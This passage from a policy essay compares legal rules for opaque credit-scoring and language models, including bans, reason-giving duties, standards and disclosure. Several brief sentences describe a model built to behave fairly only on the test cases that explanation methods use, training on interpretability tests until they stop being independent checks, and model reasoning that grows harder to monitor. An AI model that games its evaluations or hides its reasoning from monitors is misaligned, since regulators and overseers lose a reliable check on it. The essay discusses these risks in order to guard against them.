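Within one field, a lawmaker could set a numerical limit on a model's size, as with speed limits. A credit law might allow at most 20 rows of points, each based on one fact in the applicant's file. Rudin's methods explicitly make a similar trade between size and accuracy. They penalise larger models, so that, for example, an extra rule stays in only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

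A provider could try to get around the 20-row limit by selling a table with a single row, "score from partner agency", and moving the forest to the agency. The law would then have to define "fact", and somebody would have to enforce that definition. A row limit would also be useless for X-rays. All four claims are reasonably convincing for loans and similar scores, but the last two are doubtful for many other high-risk uses.

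### Six rules compared

A lawmaker who accepts part of this argument can act on it in several ways.

| Rule | What it requires now | Who decides whether a provider complies | What happens as science advances | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on opaque models in named uses | A readable model for, say, credit scoring | An authority applying a definition in the law | Nothing until lawmakers amend it | Give the use another name |
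| Rudin's rule | A readable model wherever one performs as well | Whoever judges the comparison | It tightens as simple models improve | Build a poor simple model to compare |
| Specific reasons | True reasons for each refusal | Regulators and courts, often after a complaint | More models can meet it | Send plausible reasons that played no part |
| State-of-the-art clause | Methods that engineers generally accept | Technical experts and, in a dispute, a court | It follows the available methods | Argue that experts accept no method yet |
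| Standards revised on a schedule | Whatever the current edition specifies | Usually the provider, then an authority | It changes with each edition | Pass the test without helping anyone |
| Documentation first | A record of how the provider built and tested the system | An authority that reads the file | Nothing without a further law | Write a long file that reveals little |

If a ban covers only named uses, lawmakers can consider alternatives to opaque models separately for each use, much as judges did when they excluded self-learning systems from passenger screening. But such a ban becomes less effective over time, because companies can move opaque models to uses it doesn't name. For example, a bank forbidden to score applicants with a random forest might use one to choose which customers see a loan offer, and then approve nearly everyone who applies.

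Rudin's rule bars a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it avoids a fixed list. The burden falls on the companies that produce and sell the black box, and she suggests that selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. The seller has little reason to search hard for such a model, but a rival company or a university could expose the seller by finding one. These outsiders would need data for the search, however, and a bank cannot simply publish 400,000 loan files.

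"Equally well" also needs a number. Suppose the forest is wrong about 6% of loans and the points table about 7%. If an inspector tests each model on its own sample of 1,000 loans, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 1.1 percentage points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 loans each, the standard error falls to about 0.11 points, and the forest is clearly better. A provider that wants to keep the forest can therefore test on more loans until even a tiny advantage shows. To prevent this, the law would have to set a margin, such as two points, within which the readable model counts as performing equally well. Choosing that margin means deciding how much accuracy people should give up for a model they can read.

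Companies have commercial reasons to resist an interpretability rule. Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from a three-rule model that anyone can copy, and suggests paying its developers a lump sum and releasing it to the public. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that faithful explanations help competitors reconstruct a model, so companies may keep using black boxes. It proposes models that give each person a complete and faithful explanation without revealing the whole model. That might suit an applicant, who needs to know how her own score was calculated more than how everyone else's was.

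Some lenders also fear that applicants would game a published scoring table. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. An applicant who pays off debts to gain 25 points becomes a safer borrower too.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

American law lets lenders choose their models but regulates what they tell applicants they refuse. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her specific reasons, and saying that she did not reach the required score is not enough. The lender may use a random forest as long as it can state truthfully what counted against her.

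The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Its main point, as reproduced by the law firm Krieg DeVault, is that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The European Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion about credit scores in February 2025.

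Less than three months later, on 12 May 2025, the American regulator withdrew its circular. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it also withdrew a later circular that day, on the proper use of sample forms for refusal notices. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the bureau withdrew 67 documents together because its policy was now generally not to issue guidance. It did not dispute their content, and it planned to consider reinstating some.

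The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so American lenders must still give specific reasons. NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender may now be a little more willing to argue that its model is too complex to explain, but a judge can reject that argument based on the statute alone.

A legal duty to give reasons for decisions can keep opaque models out of a market without mentioning them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the inability to see inside AI models is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, because the law requires explainable decisions. This is one executive's remark, and he named no lender that had given up a model, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a legal obstacle to selling his company's products.

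The weakness of this duty is that a bank can invent the reasons in its refusal letters. An authority can check for this by rerunning a sample of refusals with the stated reason removed. If a letter blames the applicant's debts, but the model still produces a refusal when her debts are set low, the letter is at best incomplete and the bank should have to explain the discrepancy.

Colorado is about to add a duty that banks can meet without progress in interpretability. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Under such a law,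 the applicant would receive her 80 facts, find the false missed payment and have it removed. She would not learn whether the error had affected the decision, but the data may be more useful than the reasons to someone whose file contains an error.

### Rules that follow the science

A state-of-the-art clause, such as Parliament's 2023 rule on "all technical means available", normally becomes stricter as methods improve. An interpretability clause might not, because the models are changing too. Maxwell and Dumas described a game of catch-up between new explanation techniques and new, more complex kinds of AI.

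A clause that requires only what is possible may require the least from providers whose systems people understand poorly. Large language models illustrate this problem. In April 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to explain models fully. According to Lindsey, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

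A rule that requires good interpretability results could also undermine the tests it relies on. Amodei recommends that developers be very hesitant to train models on the results of these tests, because the tests then stop being an independent check. A developer that needs a good result to sell its model has a strong incentive to train on them anyway, and an authority would struggle to notice. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls verification a central challenge for regulation. Nobody can yet show credibly that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its parameters are public.

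If standards are revised on a schedule, providers at least know which test they must pass and when it will change. Maxwell and Dumas recommended in 2023 that European standards bodies develop a framework for "meaningful" explanations, which suit a particular reader and purpose. A committee could turn this into a test that needs no definition of interpretability. For example, a provider might give 40 loan officers the same 50 files, ten with planted errors, and show explanations to only half of the officers. If those officers caught no more errors than the rest, the explanations would fail. Every three years, the committee could raise the pass mark or add a harder task.

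This would address the doubt raised by earlier experiments, in which explanations often failed to help people catch mistakes. But a provider could choose errors that its explanations happen to reveal, so somebody else should plant the errors. Maxwell and Dumas also warn that transparency duties under data-protection law have sometimes turned into box-ticking. A schedule works only if the committee keeps to it, and the European standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the Act.

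### What the 1970 emission limits can teach

Lawmakers have sometimes required technology before it was ready. The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act are a well-known example, and *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) cites a study of them as "technology-forcing" policy. Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year, although no company had a production car that met this limit. The manufacturers protested and obtained several delays, so the full limits applied only in the early 1980s, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from 1975.

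Congress set the required result and let engineers choose the method, and the deadline changed what companies built even though it slipped. That offers some encouragement to people who want an interpretability rule. A law could likewise set a 2030 deadline for explanations that nobody can produce today.

The comparison fails because interpretability can't be measured the way emissions can. A technician can attach an instrument to an exhaust pipe and measure the grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and another laboratory will get roughly the same figure, so "ninety per cent less" had a definite meaning in 1970. Nobody can say what it would mean for a random forest to be 90% more interpretable, so neither the provider nor the authority would know when the provider had met the target.

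Cheating is also harder to catch with explanations than with emissions. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory test and reduce their emissions only during it, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. A provider can similarly make a model behave fairly only on the artificial cases that explanation methods use. An authority can test for unfair results on real applications, but it often has no true explanation to compare with the one it received.

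Lawmakers could force progress on the parts of interpretability that regulators can measure. Suppose a bank sends letters to 1,000 applicants it refused, each naming a change that would have reversed the decision. An authority can rerun the applications with those changes and count how many letters were right. The law could require 95% to be right at first and 99% later. This would measure whether the letters are true, but not whether they mention what mattered most or whether applicants understand them.

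A technology-forcing law may be unnecessary for loans, because the points table already exists. The car emissions precedent is a poor fit for language models. Carmakers in 1970 knew that cleaner exhaust was chemically possible, whereas nobody knows whether a person will ever be able to follow how a large language model gets from input to output.

### Disclosure first

Supporters of documentation duties often defend them as a step towards explanation. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that disclosure is a precondition for explanation, not an alternative to it. In Almada's view, explanation methods are useful for scientific scrutiny but open to manipulation elsewhere, and publishing source code or requiring interpretable models may add little understanding. Disclosing how a company developed and uses a system can greatly reduce opportunities for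 manipulation.

The weight SHAP gave to the applicant's debts and missed payment depended on which past applicants the bank compared her with. If the provider had to record its explanation method and comparison group before anyone applied, the bank could not pick a group that suited it after she complained.

*High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) defends disclosure to a narrower audience. Under the Act, expert authorities can examine confidential information that companies would never publish. This deals with secrecy, but Söderlund notes that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and that an authority that receives everything may still be unable to understand a complex model.

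In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability methods were still too immature for a law to require companies to inspect their models with them, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted companies to publish their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which were more responsible. This position suits a company that sells opaque models, but it is also hard to refute for language models. It does not apply to credit scoring, where a lawmaker can already ask for a points table.

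Fourteen months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the nature of the risks was unclear, but that it was now time for binding regulation. He proposed that independent bodies test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block a release. So at least one prominent supporter of disclosure did treat it as a stage. But the next stage he proposed was compulsory testing for particular dangers, with no requirement that people be able to follow how a model reaches its outputs. Those dangers also don't include decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan.

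Rudin objects that explaining black-box models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, because it makes them acceptable where an interpretable model would do. She also points to incentives that disclosure does not change. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Gyevnar and colleagues describe a related proposal by Edwards and Veale for a "right to better decisions", supported by tools such as data-protection impact assessments.

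The Act's grace period for older systems gives the critics some evidence, because it rewards providers for keeping those systems. But this is a fault in the transition rules, not in documentation itself.

The technical file could become a first step toward an interpretability rule if Annex IV also required providers to report how accurate the best interpretable model was on the same task, as Rudin's weaker proposal would. Authorities would then know within a few years how much accuracy would be lost in each field under a ban on opaque models. Lawmakers could set a date in advance for deciding whether to apply Rudin's stricter rule.

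### The forest and a language model under each rule

Suppose the bank is choosing between its forest and a large language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and decides by itself.

| Rule | The forest | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on opaque models in credit | The bank switches to a points table | It may extract facts for a person to check, but not decide |
| Rudin's rule | It goes if a table performs within the permitted margin | It stays only if it clearly beats every readable model |
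| Specific reasons | It stays if reruns yield true reasons | It stays only if altered statements yield true reasons |
| State-of-the-art clause | It stays, with every accepted explanation method | It stays, perhaps with weaker explanations |
| Standards revised on a schedule | It stays while its explanations pass the current test | The same, but passing is harder |
| Documentation first | It stays | It stays |

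In practice, the two systems differ most under the duty to give reasons. The bank can change each of the forest's 80 facts in turn to see which ones affect the decision. The language model reads a bank statement, which has no such list, so the bank would have to decide whether to alter a single payment, every payment to the same shop, or the order of the entries. If deleting one €30 payment to a betting company turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant has a reason she can dispute. But the model can also give different answers to the same statement. If it refuses her in 62 runs out of 100 and approves her in the rest, part of the true reason for her refusal is chance, and it is hard to see how a bank could put that in a letter and keep using the model.
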